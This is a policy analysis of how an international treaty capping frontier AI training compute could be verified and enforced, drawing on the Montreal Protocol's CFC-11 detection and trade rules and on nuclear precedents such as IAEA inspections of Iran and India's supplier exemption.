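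In May 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and colleagues published such a calculation in *Nature*, based on samples from remote sites around the world. The decline in CFC-11 had slowed by about half after 2012. Annual emissions were about 13,000 tonnes, or 25%, above their 2002–2012 average, with a margin of error of 5,000 tonnes. The team thought leaks from old products could not explain a rise that large. The gap between the two hemispheres had also widened, which put the source in the northern hemisphere, and measurements in Hawaii pointed to eastern Asia.

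Eighteen companies in ten Chinese provinces soon told investigators from the Environmental Investigation Agency that they used CFC-11 to make insulating foam because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives.

To find the source more precisely, Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol and colleagues used two stations downwind of China, on the South Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma. The stations measured the air many times a day, and the team used wind models to trace each spike to its origin. Their May 2019 study found that eastern China had emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mostly from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. That explained at least 40% to 60% of the global rise. Nobody could locate the rest, because the stations could not detect emissions from most of the world.

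Chinese officials meanwhile inspected foam factories and closed illegal plants, and emissions fell. Montzka and colleagues found in 2021 that global emissions had fallen by 18,000 tonnes, or 26%, between 2018 and 2019, to near their 2008–2012 level. Sunyoung Park and colleagues found the same year that eastern China's emissions in 2019 were about 10,000 tonnes below their 2014–2017 average, a decrease that accounted for over half of the global fall.

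About five years passed between the start of the rise in CFC-11 emissions and its publication. By then, illegal producers had put much of their CFC-11 into foam. Montzka and colleagues estimated that 90,000 to 725,000 extra tonnes were still inside products at the start of 2020 and would leak out over time. They expected limited damage to the ozone layer if emissions stayed low, so the delay was tolerable.

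The monitoring network still has gaps, including much of Africa, South America and Asia. According to UNEP, in November 2025 the parties asked their secretariat to keep evaluating possible sites for new stations in countries that volunteer, and gave it $100,000 for the work in 2026. They also asked the Multilateral Fund to take the cost of stations into account when considering pilot projects. They requested another expert analysis of the unexplained HFC-23 emissions and invited countries with relevant factories to explain, voluntarily, how they estimate their emissions.

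### What could reveal a hidden data centre

AI training gives off heat, but nothing that mixes through the atmosphere and lets scientists measure the world's total from a few stations. The nearest equivalent is a calculation from sales records:

undeclared chips = chips made − chips destroyed − chips declared

Scher and colleagues want manufacturers and distributors to hand over their records for the previous few years. They argue that even a classified government programme will probably have bought its chips through traceable channels at some point.

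Public information already helps to trace AI chips. *How to Catch a GPU* uses figures from Epoch AI, an American research organisation, which counted 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China and the rest to a mix of smaller and unknown owners. It had identified the buildings that housed only 15% of the total, though it was looking only for large sites. Governments with access to private records could do much better.

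Governments would have to trace nearly all of the chips, because even a small percentage of 20 million is a lot. If all the chips were H100s, governments would have to trace 99.84% of them to leave fewer than the 32,000 needed for a 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP. For a run of 10^24 FLOP, they would have to trace 99.998%. These percentages are stricter than necessary, since hundreds of unrelated owners may hold the missing chips and no single government could use them all. But they show why records alone are unlikely to be enough under a low compute limit.

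*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* prefers tracking chips to searching for secret data centres. Few companies make the chips, and developers may learn to spread one training run over many small sites, none of which would look suspicious. *How to Catch a GPU* points out that if a treaty tracked every new chip from the factory, inspectors would need to search only once, for chips that owners had bought before the treaty and not declared.

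*How to Catch a GPU* considers satellite images reliable for finding data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s. It says cooling equipment is the main feature that distinguishes them from other big buildings. Scher and colleagues note that even public satellite images show the power lines serving aluminium smelters and desalination plants, which use about as much electricity as large data centres. They also expect governments to share electricity data more willingly than intelligence. Baker and colleagues suggest asking for information from companies that supply other specialised equipment for data centres.

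People who work on a secret project, or live near it, may report it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) recommends giving them secure and anonymous channels. It also suggests that world leaders publicly declare secret frontier development a serious offence, even for people following orders. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) points to reward schemes that pay informants 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties. Such a scheme could work against a company, but a government will not fine itself for its own secret project, so the treaty body would need its own reward fund. Informants might also need asylum.

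States could agree not to obstruct this monitoring. The United States and the Soviet Union did so in 1972 in their first agreement limiting long-range missiles, which relied entirely on "national technical means", chiefly satellites, to verify compliance. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* notes that later treaties up to New START also barred interference with monitoring.

An AI treaty would still need its own version of the Additional Protocol, so that inspectors could follow up a suspicious image or tip. States might have to declare data centres and the factories that assemble AI servers, and admit inspectors to a suspect building within a day. Speed would matter more than it does for nuclear sites, because chips leave no trace comparable to uranium particles once they are removed.

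### Detectability by size

The table shows how these signs weaken as a hidden cluster gets smaller. Its figures are based on about one kilowatt per H100, including supporting equipment, and on chips running at the usual 40% of top speed. The times cover computing only.

| Undeclared H100s | Power | Time for a run of 10^26 FLOP | Time for a run of 10^24 FLOP | Most useful signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
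| 300,000 | 300 megawatts | 10 days | 2 hours | Satellite images, power lines, sales records, many staff and suppliers |
| 30,000 | 30 megawatts | 96 days | 1 day | Satellite images, electricity data, sales records |
| 3,000 | 3 megawatts | 2.6 years | 10 days | Sales records, tips; satellite images may fail |
| 300 | 0.3 megawatts | 26 years | 96 days | Sales records and tips |

A cluster in the top row would be among the largest industrial users of electricity in most countries, and a government would struggle to keep it secret even without a treaty. A cluster in the bottom row uses about as much power as a large supermarket. *How to Catch a GPU* notes that a small site also employs fewer people and attracts less attention, so it leaves fewer records.

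False alarms are the other difficulty. Baker divides the search for secret nuclear plants into two steps. A cheap method picks out suspicious places, and a more expensive and reliable one checks them. Suppose 5,000 buildings in a country could each hold 30,000 chips, and satellite analysis wrongly flags 2% of the buildings. Inspectors would have to visit 100 sites with no undeclared chips, which they could manage in a year. If 500,000 buildings could each hold 300 chips, they would have to visit 10,000 such sites at the same error rate. The host government would accuse them of harassment long before they finished, and the complaint might be justified.

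So a treaty with a limit of 10^26 could rely on satellites to find most hidden sites that mattered, at least while training methods stayed about as efficient as they are now. With a limit of 10^24, it would depend mainly on records and informants. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that as the limit falls, finding hidden chips fails before monitoring known sites or tracking new production does.

### What the nuclear record is worth

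Baker examines how often nuclear verification has missed serious violations and finds no known major failure in the strongest system of each kind: full safeguards with the Additional Protocol, the US-Soviet missile treaties with on-site inspection, and the sensors that detect nuclear tests. The weaker systems before them did fail. Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret nuclear facilities under ordinary safeguards without the IAEA noticing. In Syria's case, the agency did not conclude that a building had "very likely" been a reactor until several years after Israel bombed it.

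Baker acknowledges that the good record is less impressive than it sounds. He knows of no state that tried to build or run a secret plant for making bomb material while the Additional Protocol applied to it, so the protocol has hardly been tested against the kind of cheating it was written to catch. Perhaps it deters cheating, or perhaps likely cheats refuse to join. The record would also omit any programme that remained secret.

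For AI training runs that need thousands of specialised chips, he thinks governments could reduce the main difficulties to a level that nuclear negotiators managed, if they prepare. Engineers would have to develop secure and affordable ways to check chips without exposing what is on them. Governments would also have to set up a modest inspection system early, with powers they could expand quickly. Nuclear inspection grew this way, from research reactors to all of a country's nuclear facilities, and from medium-range missiles to long-range ones.

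Three years later, neither preparation is complete. The chip-checking methods described in the previous section are still mostly untested against a hostile state, and no international body has even modest powers to inspect AI chips. But political interest has grown since 2023, when Baker wrote that governments gave AI security a fairly low priority and would be less willing to accept costly inspections than they had been for nuclear weapons. More than 30 leaders have since called for international oversight, and the attack on Hugging Face has given them a concrete reason.

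The nuclear example has become less reassuring. New START has lapsed, and inspectors remain shut out of Iran's key nuclear sites. A state can end inspections under the Additional Protocol, the strongest form, by withdrawing its cooperation, as Iran did in 2021. Because Iran was no longer applying the Protocol, its case doesn't count as a failure of that system to detect a violation.

### How much certainty is enough

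No treaty could prove that a country has no undeclared chips. Paul Nitze, President Reagan's arms control adviser, gave a more useful standard when he defended a missile treaty before the Senate in 1988. He said verification was effective if the United States could detect a militarily significant violation early enough to respond and deny the other side any benefit from it, even if smaller violations went unnoticed.

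In terms of time, the standard is:

time to detect + time to respond < time the violator needs

If a forbidden run takes 96 days on 30,000 hidden chips and other governments need 30 days to respond, inspectors have 66 days from the start of the run to find it. They have longer if they can spot the site during construction, since a site of that size takes many months to build.

A hidden cluster that one treaty can tolerate could defeat another that sets a lower limit on training compute. Suppose a cluster of 3,000 chips has a 10% chance of being exposed each month. A training run of 10^26 FLOP would take it about 32 months, by which time the chance of exposure would be around 96%. A run of 10^24 FLOP would take ten days, with a 3% chance of exposure.

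War on the Rocks recommends that the parties agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach. This would be harder for AI than for missiles. A few extra missiles made little difference to a country that already faced thousands, but people who fear superintelligence think one forbidden model could be catastrophic. For them, almost any hidden cluster above the limit is significant, so Nitze's standard becomes nearly as demanding as certainty about every chip. No search method can meet that standard for clusters of a few hundred chips, so their position, though consistent, leads towards removing or shutting down chips on a large scale.

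In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda and McKeon (2026) warn against designing verification around the worst case. Both have worked on nuclear weapons policy, and they understand why governments do it. The more damage a technology could cause, the harder it is to dismiss any frightening possibility, and American planners never stopped worrying about a Soviet first strike. With AI, people worry about a superintelligence that escapes control or a rival that reaches a key threshold first. They also point out that politics has limited nuclear verification more than technology has.

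The 1963 test-ban talks support their warning. The United States held out for more inspections than the Soviet Union would allow, so neither side got any inspections of underground tests. The Soviet offer of three a year would have left some doubt about small explosions, but a country that wanted to develop new weapons would have needed a series of tests, each risking exposure.

The comparison has limits, since a cheating state might need only one successful training run. Even so, a government should compare an imperfect treaty with what it would know about its rival without one. Inspectors who would probably find 30,000 hidden chips within two months are better than no inspectors for any government that would otherwise have to assume its rival was racing. The treaty would be worse than no treaty only if it led that government to give up its own intelligence gathering or its ability to respond.

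## Responding to a breach

Finding a forbidden training run does little good unless other governments can stop or punish it in time. A breach of the NPT can lead to UN sanctions if the major powers agree, while a breach of the Montreal Protocol usually leads to a timetable for returning to compliance and some financial help.

### How a nuclear case reaches the Security Council

The IAEA's founding statute and the UN Charter lay out the steps:

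1. Inspectors report a problem to the agency's director general, who passes it to the Board of Governors, a group of 35 member states.
2. The board decides whether the state has failed to comply, normally by a simple majority of those voting, and calls on it to put things right.
3. The board reports the state to the UN Security Council.
4. The Council can demand cooperation, impose sanctions or authorise force. This takes nine of its 15 votes, and any of the five permanent members can veto it. They are the same five countries that the NPT recognises as nuclear-weapon states.

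The statute sets no firm deadlines for these steps. The agency's own penalties are mild, since it can only withdraw technical aid, ask for the return of equipment and suspend a state's membership rights. Wasil (2024) concludes in *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* that enforcement often depends on what individual countries, especially the superpowers, want.

### Iran's two referrals

Iran's Natanz plant became public in August 2002, but the IAEA's board did not find Iran in non-compliance until September 2005. It reported Iran to the Security Council the following February. The Council told Iran to stop enriching uranium, and when Iran refused, it imposed sanctions in December 2006, more than four years after the plant became public. The Council tightened the sanctions three times by 2010, with Russia and China voting in favour each time. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran accepted limits on its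 nuclear programme and wide inspections in return for sanctions relief. The United States left the deal in 2018, although the IAEA had found that Iran was keeping to the limits, and Iran began to exceed them a year later.

The 2015 deal got around the veto with a procedure known as snapback. If a participant complained of a serious breach, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member could therefore use its veto to restore the sanctions, but not to block them. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025. According to The Times of Israel's *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring*, the sanctions returned on 27 September. They freeze Iranian assets abroad and halt arms deals.

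Russia and China say the sanctions on Iran never came back, because the resolution behind the 2015 deal expired in October 2025. Tehran Times' *End of the 'unipolar order'* reports that the Security Council has been unable to agree on a chair for the committee that supervises the sanctions, so the committee cannot meet. On 17 September 2026, the two countries vetoed an American draft to keep a panel of experts monitoring the sanctions. Eleven of the 15 members voted for it (Massoud 2026, *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring*). The General Assembly debated the veto two weeks later, but it cannot overturn vetoes.

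On 12 June 2025 the IAEA board again found Iran in non-compliance, over uranium traces at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, according to 24 Chasa's *За първи път от 20 години МААЕ докладва Иран на ООН*, and Iran then suspended cooperation. A year later the board demanded an account of the missing uranium but did not refer Iran to the UN Security Council, according to JNS's *IAEA board passes resolution demanding Iran nuclear reporting*. The board voted 23 to 3 to do so on 9 September 2026, 454 days after the non-compliance finding. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) describes Council action as unlikely because Russia and China oppose the referral.

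The Council did discuss the case in late October despite Russian and Chinese objections, according to PressTV's *China slams US policy on Iran* (2026), because permanent members cannot veto procedural decisions such as what goes on the agenda. The discussion has not reopened the sites to inspectors. On 18 November the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, said the agency could not tell where Iran's nuclear material was or what had happened to it (Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي: لا نعرف أين مواد إيران النووية* (2026)). On 29 November Iran's nuclear chief repeated that inspectors could not enter the bombed sites until the agency condemned the attacks, according to Savage Minds' *Iran’s Nuclear Standoff*. Gulf News' *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb* notes no verified evidence that Iran has used the gap in inspections to move towards a bomb, but nobody can rule it out.

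### Montreal's non-compliance procedure

The ozone parties' 1992 procedure works as follows:

1. A case begins when another party complains, when the secretariat notices a problem in the data, or when a state reports itself. A state that reports itself explains why it cannot comply despite its best efforts.
2. The Implementation Committee, which usually meets twice a year, examines the case and works out a plan with dates. A committee member whose own case is under review takes no part in drafting the recommendation.
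3. All the parties decide at their annual meeting. They can offer help, issue a caution or suspend some of the state's rights under the treaty, including its rights to trade and to receive money.

No country has a veto, and a two-thirds vote is enough if consensus fails. The Stimson Center thinks publicly naming states that fall short encourages them to comply.

### Russia's missed deadline

In May 1995 Russia told the other parties that it and four other former communist countries might miss the January 1996 deadline for ending CFC production and use. It asked for more time. The Soviet economy had collapsed, and Russia's CFC factories had no money to convert. The Implementation Committee treated the statement as a self-report.

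In December 1995 the parties declined to move the deadline but supported foreign aid for Russia. In return they wanted better data and a detailed phase-out plan. They also barred Russia from selling CFCs to industrialised countries other than former Soviet republics, which were not to resell them. Russia objected to this condition, but the meeting adopted the decision anyway.

Russia could not draw on the Multilateral Fund because the Protocol classed it as a developed country. The Global Environment Facility, an international fund for environmental projects, helped companies switch from CFCs to substitutes. In 1998 ten governments pledged $19 million, through the World Bank, towards closing the seven Russian plants that made CFCs and halons. The plants stopped production in December 2000, almost five years late, and in 2002 the parties noted that Russia had completed its phase-out.

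This patience allowed smugglers to sell Russian CFCs in the United States and western Europe during those years. Still, $19 million was a small sum for closing some of the last big CFC plants in the industrialised world. The approach worked because Russia had no strategic reason to keep making CFCs, so other governments could simply pay to close the factories.

### Parties that cannot comply and parties that will not

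Russia in 1995 lacked the means to comply, while Iran today is withholding access that it could give. Help solves the problem only when a state lacks the means, but a state that is unwilling to comply has good reason to claim that it lacks them too.

According to the Arms Control Association, Iran's ambassador told the IAEA board in September that safe access to the bombed sites was "materially impossible". This may have been partly true, because the buildings were damaged and possibly contaminated. But Iran and the agency had already signed an agreement in Cairo in 2025 that dealt with those concerns. Asharq Al-Awsat reports that Iran now says inspectors can return only after a wider political deal. A good test of whether a stated obstacle is real is therefore to offer help with it and see whether the state accepts.

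Political scientists have long disagreed about which kind of breach is more common. In the 1990s Abram and Antonia Chayes argued that most breaches come from vague rules, weak administration or changed circumstances, so governments should manage them with help and persuasion. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied that compliance looks easy because most treaties require little, and that a treaty needs stronger penalties when it requires states to give up something valuable. A cap on frontier training would require states to give up a great deal, so their argument seems the better guide for an AI treaty's central limit.

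Many smaller breaches would still resemble Russia's. A country with few officials might register its chips late or miss a small cluster in a university basement, and Montreal's procedure would suit such cases well. But a run of 10^26 FLOP would occupy 32,000 H100s for 90 days, so someone would have deliberately broken the rule, though it might be a company acting without its government's knowledge. That government could quickly prove its good faith by ordering the company to stop.

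A slow corrective plan would be useless against a run of that kind. Under the ozone procedure, a state has three months to answer another party's complaint, and the run would be over by then. The five years that Russia took would allow 20 such runs in a row. A country that stops making CFCs also stops adding to the damage, but a country that ends its training programme late may already have the forbidden model.

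### What an AI treaty could do, in order

The natural first response to a suspected breach is to question the accused state and then send inspectors at short notice. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a useful model in the "challenge inspection," which any member can request of another with as little as 12 hours' notice before inspectors arrive in the country. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote to stop it, so a few allies of the accused state cannot block it. However, no member has ever requested one, which suggests that governments are reluctant to accuse each other openly. An AI treaty should therefore let the inspectorate start an inspection itself.

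If inspectors find signs of a forbidden run, the next step is to halt it while they investigate. A mistaken halt would be inconvenient but affordable. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, idling 32,000 H100s for two weeks would cost about $21.5 million. The treaty body could compensate a developer found innocent, which would make it easier to order a halt on incomplete evidence.

A government that refused to halt the run could lose chip deliveries and access to foreign AI models. Losing access to a model would immediately hurt a country whose companies depend on it, but stopping chip deliveries would take longer to have an effect because the chips already in the country would keep working. Some researchers have proposed chips that need a new digital licence every few weeks, which would let the treaty body disable them after delivery. These chips would first have to replace much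 of the current stock, and their owners would worry about who controlled the licences.

Broader sanctions would follow. Scher and colleagues list diplomacy, economic sanctions and visa bans as the standard tools. The less likely a penalty is, the larger it must be. In the earlier example, a state gained 1 point by racing while its rival held back, so the expected penalty had to exceed 1 point. If there is an 80% chance that inspectors catch the run and a 50% chance that governments then punish it, the overall chance of punishment is 40%, and the penalty must exceed 2.5 points (1 ÷ 0.4). If the state can veto its own punishment, that chance falls to zero and no penalty is large enough to deter it.

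### The argument over force

Scher and colleagues' plan goes further by allowing countries to use other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the development of superintelligence if pressure fails. Their draft also includes a process for settling disputes, meant to prevent unnecessary action of this kind. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in 2025 that major powers would sabotage a rival's attempt at AI dominance even without a treaty. They described methods ranging from cyberattacks to strikes on data centres.

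The main argument for force is that it could work faster than sanctions. Sanctions took years to bring Iran to an agreement, while a training run may take three months. A large data centre is fixed, visible and dependent on power and cooling, so an attacker could stop it quickly. If a forbidden model might kill everyone, as Scher and colleagues fear, even a dangerous attack could be the smaller risk. A credible threat might also make an attack unnecessary.

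Much of the case against responding with military force comes from recent events in Iran. The strikes of June 2025 wrecked parts of Iran's enrichment infrastructure, but the uranium remains unaccounted for. Iran's foreign minister later asked whether the IAEA board's resolutions were giving political cover to attacks, according to Tehran Times' *IAEA board passes anti-Iran resolution despite objections*. Iran also says that inspections during a war could help its enemies choose targets. Whatever Iran's motives, any government that expected to be bombed after a bad report would have the same reason to keep inspectors out.

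An attack might not remove the danger, because a developer could copy the latest checkpoint elsewhere before the missiles arrived. Later projects would probably move to smaller, hidden sites. Both leading AI powers have nuclear weapons, so a strike on either could start a war far worse than the breach.

The treaty would be better without a clause authorising force, which would make every inspection look like preparation for an attack. The UN Charter already lets the Security Council authorise force and recognises a right of self-defence, although it is doubtful that training a model could ever trigger that right. Governments that wanted to deter cheating by threatening force could do so without the clause.

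### A suspected breach, day by day

Suppose a treaty bans training runs above 10^26 FLOP, and a company in Country A secretly starts one on 32,000 H100s that it had declared were serving customers. An inspectorate with its own director reports to a council of 15 states, which includes the United States and China but not Country A. The deadlines and voting rules in this example are invented.

| Day | What happens | Who decides |
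|---|---|---|
| 0 | The run begins | The company |
| 20 | Power readings resemble training, and Country A receives questions | The director alone |
| 22 | The answers are unconvincing, and the director orders an inspection | The director, unless 12 of the 15 council members object within 12 hours |
| 23 | Inspectors arrive | No further decision needed |
| 26 | Inspectors confirm training, and Country A must halt the run for 14 days | The director, unless 10 council members vote to lift the order |
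| 33 | The council rules on whether there is a breach | Eight of the 15 members |
| 34 | Deliveries of chips and access to foreign models stop | Automatic if Country A has not halted the run |
| 47 | Economic sanctions begin | Ten of the 15 members |
| 90 | The run would finish | |

If the government did not know about the run, it can order the company to stop on day 26, when the run is 29% complete. Inspectors then watch the company delete the checkpoints, and the council may only need to issue a caution. The inspectors cannot be certain that nobody kept a copy, but an unfinished model is worth much less than a finished one.

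If the government is behind the run, it will ignore the order. Sanctions begin when the run is more than half complete, which leaves 43 days to change the government's mind. Judging by Iran's record, that is far too short. Against a determined state, these penalties would work mainly by deterring it before day 0. They would deter it only if it expected them to follow almost automatically. The IAEA's timetable would not create that expectation, since 454 days passed between the board's latest finding on Iran and its referral, enough time for Country A to complete five such runs.

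### If the United States or China objects

Now suppose the United States and China can each veto the council's rulings, and Country A is a close partner of China. China vetoes the finding on day 33, so the automatic penalties never start. The United States, Taiwan and the Netherlands could still stop exports of chips and chip-making machines under their own laws, but Country A already has the 32,000 chips it needs.

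The snapback procedure offers a way around this. The penalties could begin on day 34 unless the council voted to stop them, and the veto would apply to that vote. China alone could then no longer protect Country A, because the United States could block any attempt to lift the penalties. But one power could also keep an unjustified penalty in place. To limit this risk, the drafters could require a finding by the inspectors first and make each penalty expire after, say, 60 days unless the inspectors renewed the finding. Even so, the dispute over Iran's sanctions shows that two major powers can deny that a penalty exists. The penalties would still require China to stop its own companies from trading with Country A, and no voting rule could force it to.

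The hardest case is a breach by the United States or China. The drafters could bar the accused state from voting, as the ozone committee does, but few countries would dare to impose serious sanctions on either power. The most credible penalty would be for the rival to resume its own training. Suppose the payoffs in the earlier example repeat every year. The cheating power gets 4 points instead of 3 in the first year, then 1 instead of 3 in each later year, because both sides are now racing. It is worse off by the end of the second year. But if one year's lead is enough to win the race permanently, that threat will not deter either power.

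In a dispute between the United States and China, the early steps matter most, so a veto on inspections or temporary halts would do more harm than a veto on sanctions. Neither government would readily let an international official shut down one of its largest data centres. They might be more willing if the halt lasted only two weeks, their own inspectors were present and the treaty body compensated them for mistaken halts.

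## Dealing with countries that stay outside

A country that never joins an AI treaty breaks no promise by training a forbidden model, so the penalties in the previous section would not apply. But the parties can control their own trade with that country.

How urgently a treaty must deal with outsiders depends on how far they lag behind. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If only the United States and China paused, the next closest developer would probably need a couple of years. A treaty meant to last longer than that has to bring the other capable countries in or hold them back.

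### Montreal's trade rules

UNEP's *Article 4* gives the Montreal Protocol's rules on trade with non-parties. Parties had to ban imports of CFCs and halons from non-parties starting in January 1990, and exports to them starting in January 1993. Later amendments added similar bans for other chemicals. The ban for HFCs begins only in 2033, so the 22 parties that have not ratified the Kigali Amendment still have several years to do so.

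The milder 1987 wording, given in an older version of UNEP's *Article 4*, barred only developing-country parties from exporting to non-parties. Richer exporters instead faced an accounting rule, which appears in the treaty text printed in East Germany's law gazette, the Gesetzblatt der DDR (1989). From 1993, they would no longer be able to subtract sales to non-parties when calculating their consumption. A country that made 100 tonnes and sold 20 to non-parties would have to report consumption of 100 tonnes instead of 80, so each tonne sold to a non-party left one less for customers at home. In 1990 the parties replaced this rule with the full export ban.

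The parties also drew up a list of products containing CFCs or halons, such as refrigerators, car air conditioners and aerosol sprays, and banned their import from non-parties. They considered restricting goods made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFC-113. In 1993 they concluded that this was not feasible, because a finished board showed no sign of how the factory had cleaned it. An AI treaty would have the same difficulty. A customs officer can recognise an AI chip, and a regulator can find out which model runs an online service, but neither can tell whether AI helped to design a car.

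Article 4 has an exception for non-parties that meet the limits, which makes it much fairer. Parties may trade with a non-party as if it had joined, provided a meeting of the parties finds that the country fully complies and has submitted data to prove it. According to UNEP's *Decisions on non-Parties in compliance with the Protocol*, the parties applied this rule to Colombia in 1992. They also applied it to Belgium, Poland and Portugal in 2005, because the Protocol treats a country that has not ratified an amendment as a non-party for the chemicals in that amendment.

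### Did the bans bring countries in?

Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, wrote that the trade restrictions were meant to deny outsiders a competitive advantage and discourage CFC factories from moving to them. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* describes the result as a tipping point, with each new member shrinking the market open to everyone else until the remaining countries had little choice but to join. South Korea, which exported cars and refrigerators, joined in 1992, and histories of the Protocol often cite it as a country that the trade rules persuaded.

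The broadest statistical evidence comes from *Using Trade Provisions to Make Environmental Agreements More Dynamic*, a study of 647 environmental treaties concluded between 1945 and 2015. Treaties with more provisions restricting trade went on to gain more members and more amendments. In one case the study describes, an Atlantic tuna convention restricted imports of fish caught by ships registered in non-member countries. The ships' owners pressed their governments to join, and Belize, Honduras, Panama and others reformed their fishing rules and joined. But the statistical link is only a correlation. Negotiators may be more willing to write trade restrictions into a treaty that many countries already want.

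The evidence on Montreal itself is mixed. The same study notes that Beron and colleagues found no good reason to think the trade rules made membership more attractive. Sandler and Murdoch's *The Public Economics of the Montreal Protocol on the Ozone Layer* found that countries' CFC cuts in the late 1980s looked like those each would have made in its own interest. National income and two measures of preferences explained most of the differences between countries' cuts. This is a reason to doubt that the treaty caused the early cuts, but they came before the trade bans took effect, so the finding is weak evidence about the countries that joined later.

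The effect of the Montreal Protocol's trade bans is hard to separate from that of its funding, since China and India waited for the Multilateral Fund before they joined. The bans probably made staying out unattractive, while the fund and the available substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals made joining affordable. An AI treaty could copy the bans more easily than it could provide cheap substitutes.

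### Nuclear supply and India's exemption

Under Article III of the NPT, parties may supply nuclear material, or equipment for processing it, to a non-nuclear-weapon state only if safeguards apply to the material. The rule also covers buyers outside the treaty. At first, however, such a buyer could accept inspections of the imported items and keep the rest of its programme closed to inspectors.

After India's 1974 test, the main exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 members. It adopts legally non-binding export guidelines by consensus. In 1992 the members agreed to sell reactors and fuel to countries other than the five nuclear-weapon states only if those countries put all their nuclear material under safeguards. This rule excluded India, Pakistan and Israel.

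By the mid-2000s India's reactors were short of uranium, and the United States wanted India as a partner. In September 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its 1992 rule, which required safeguards on all of a buyer's nuclear facilities. In return, India separated its civilian nuclear plants from its military ones, agreed to put 14 of its 22 reactors under safeguards and repeated its promise not to test nuclear weapons. It did not join the NPT or stop making material for bombs. Imported fuel for its power stations also left more of its own uranium available for weapons.

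Pakistan wanted the same treatment but did not get it. China has built reactors there anyway, arguing that an agreement from before it joined the group covers them. Israel has no nuclear power stations, so an embargo on reactors and fuel has little effect on it. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that in January 2025 India had 180 warheads, Pakistan 170 and Israel 90.

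For more than thirty years, the supply rules penalized India for staying outside the NPT, but India did not give up the bomb. It eventually regained its nuclear trade without accepting the treaty's central ban, whereas Colombia kept its trade in CFCs by meeting Montreal's limits. The danger for an AI treaty is that a large country that suppliers want as an ally may conclude that it only has to wait for a similar exemption. Such an exemption would be harder to grant if the treaty, like Montreal, required outsiders to comply fully with its limits before they could trade, though a major supplier could still want one.

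### When joining pays

Scott Barrett, an economist who has studied why some environmental treaties work, gives two reasons for a treaty to restrict trade in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008). The first is to prevent "leakage", in which a polluting industry moves to countries without limits. For AI, that would mean a developer moving its training runs to a country outside the treaty. The second is to deter countries from staying out. Restrictions meant to prevent leakage need careful calculation, because they should only cancel the outsider's advantage, while those meant to deter can be less precise.

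Lecture slides from Ruhr University Bochum (2021) set out a model that Barrett published in 2016. In an illustration with invented numbers, ten equal countries each gain 1 from trade with each of the other nine. Complying with the treaty lowers a country's payoff by 3, net of the safety it gains from its own restraint. A country benefits from other countries' restraint whether or not it joins, so this benefit does not affect its choice.

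If members keep trading with outsiders, a country gets 9 − 3 = 6 by joining and 9 by staying out, so no country gains by joining, no matter how many others have joined.

Now suppose members trade only with each other, and *k* of the other nine countries have joined. A country that joins trades with those *k* members, and one that stays out trades with the 9 − *k* outsiders. Joining pays if:

k − 3 > 9 − k, or k > 6

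So joining pays once seven others are in. With six, the two choices are equal.

Fewer members are needed to make joining worthwhile if outsiders have nothing to sell one another, as when members make all the AI chips. A country that stays out then has a payoff of 0, so it does better by joining if *k* − 3 > 0, which requires at least four other members.

| Other countries already in | Joining | Staying out, if outsiders can trade with each other | Staying out, if members make all the chips |
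|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| 6 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 7 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 9 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

Below the tipping point, the ban discourages membership, because the first country to join would lose all its trade and also pay the cost of complying. Requiring eight members before the treaty enters into force would remove this risk in the version where outsiders can trade, because each of the eight would know that seven others had joined.

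In this example, a trade ban cannot make joining worthwhile for a country that would lose 9 or more points by complying, because members can take away at most the 9 points it gets from trade.

Barrett warns that strong trade restrictions may lack credibility and legitimacy, and the numbers illustrate both problems. With eight countries in and two out, each member gives up 2 points of trade to maintain the ban, so it may be tempted to make exceptions. The ban would also keep countries in a bad treaty as effectively as in a good one. Once all ten have joined, each gets 6 points instead of the 9 it had before the treaty, so they are better off only if the safety each gains from the others' restraint is worth more than 3.

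### Three kinds of outsider

Real countries differ in what they need from the others and in how much harm they could do.

| Outsider | What it could lose | What it could still do | Harm it could cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Able to build frontier models | New chips, spare parts, foreign cloud services, customers abroad | Train on the chips it already has | A forbidden model of its own |
| Hosts many chips | New chips, foreign tenants and their rent | Seize the chips, or rent them to anyone | A refuge for developers barred at home |
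| Only uses AI | New chips, cloud services, the best models | Download open models, buy from other outsiders | Misuse, and resale of chips to more capable outsiders |

Among countries outside the treaty, those able to build frontier models are the most dangerous, and an embargo would work too slowly against them. A country with 100,000 H100s can finish a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about a month. Even if nobody sold it replacements and every fault destroyed a chip, at the rate of about 9% a year given earlier, it would still have about 75,000 chips after three years. Trade pressure has to come before the country collects the chips. After that, the parties would do better to offer it something, such as a seat on the treaty's governing council.

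A country that hosts chips for others is much easier to persuade, because its business depends on foreign suppliers and customers. At $2 per chip-hour, 100,000 H100s could earn up to $1.75 billion a year. Renting 32,000 to a barred developer for 90 days, enough for a run of 10^26 FLOP, would bring in only about $138 million. If the host lost a year of lawful business as a result, the developer would have to pay more than twelve times the normal price to cover the loss. Parties could also require their own companies to obey the treaty wherever they keep their chips. The main danger is that the host seizes the chips.

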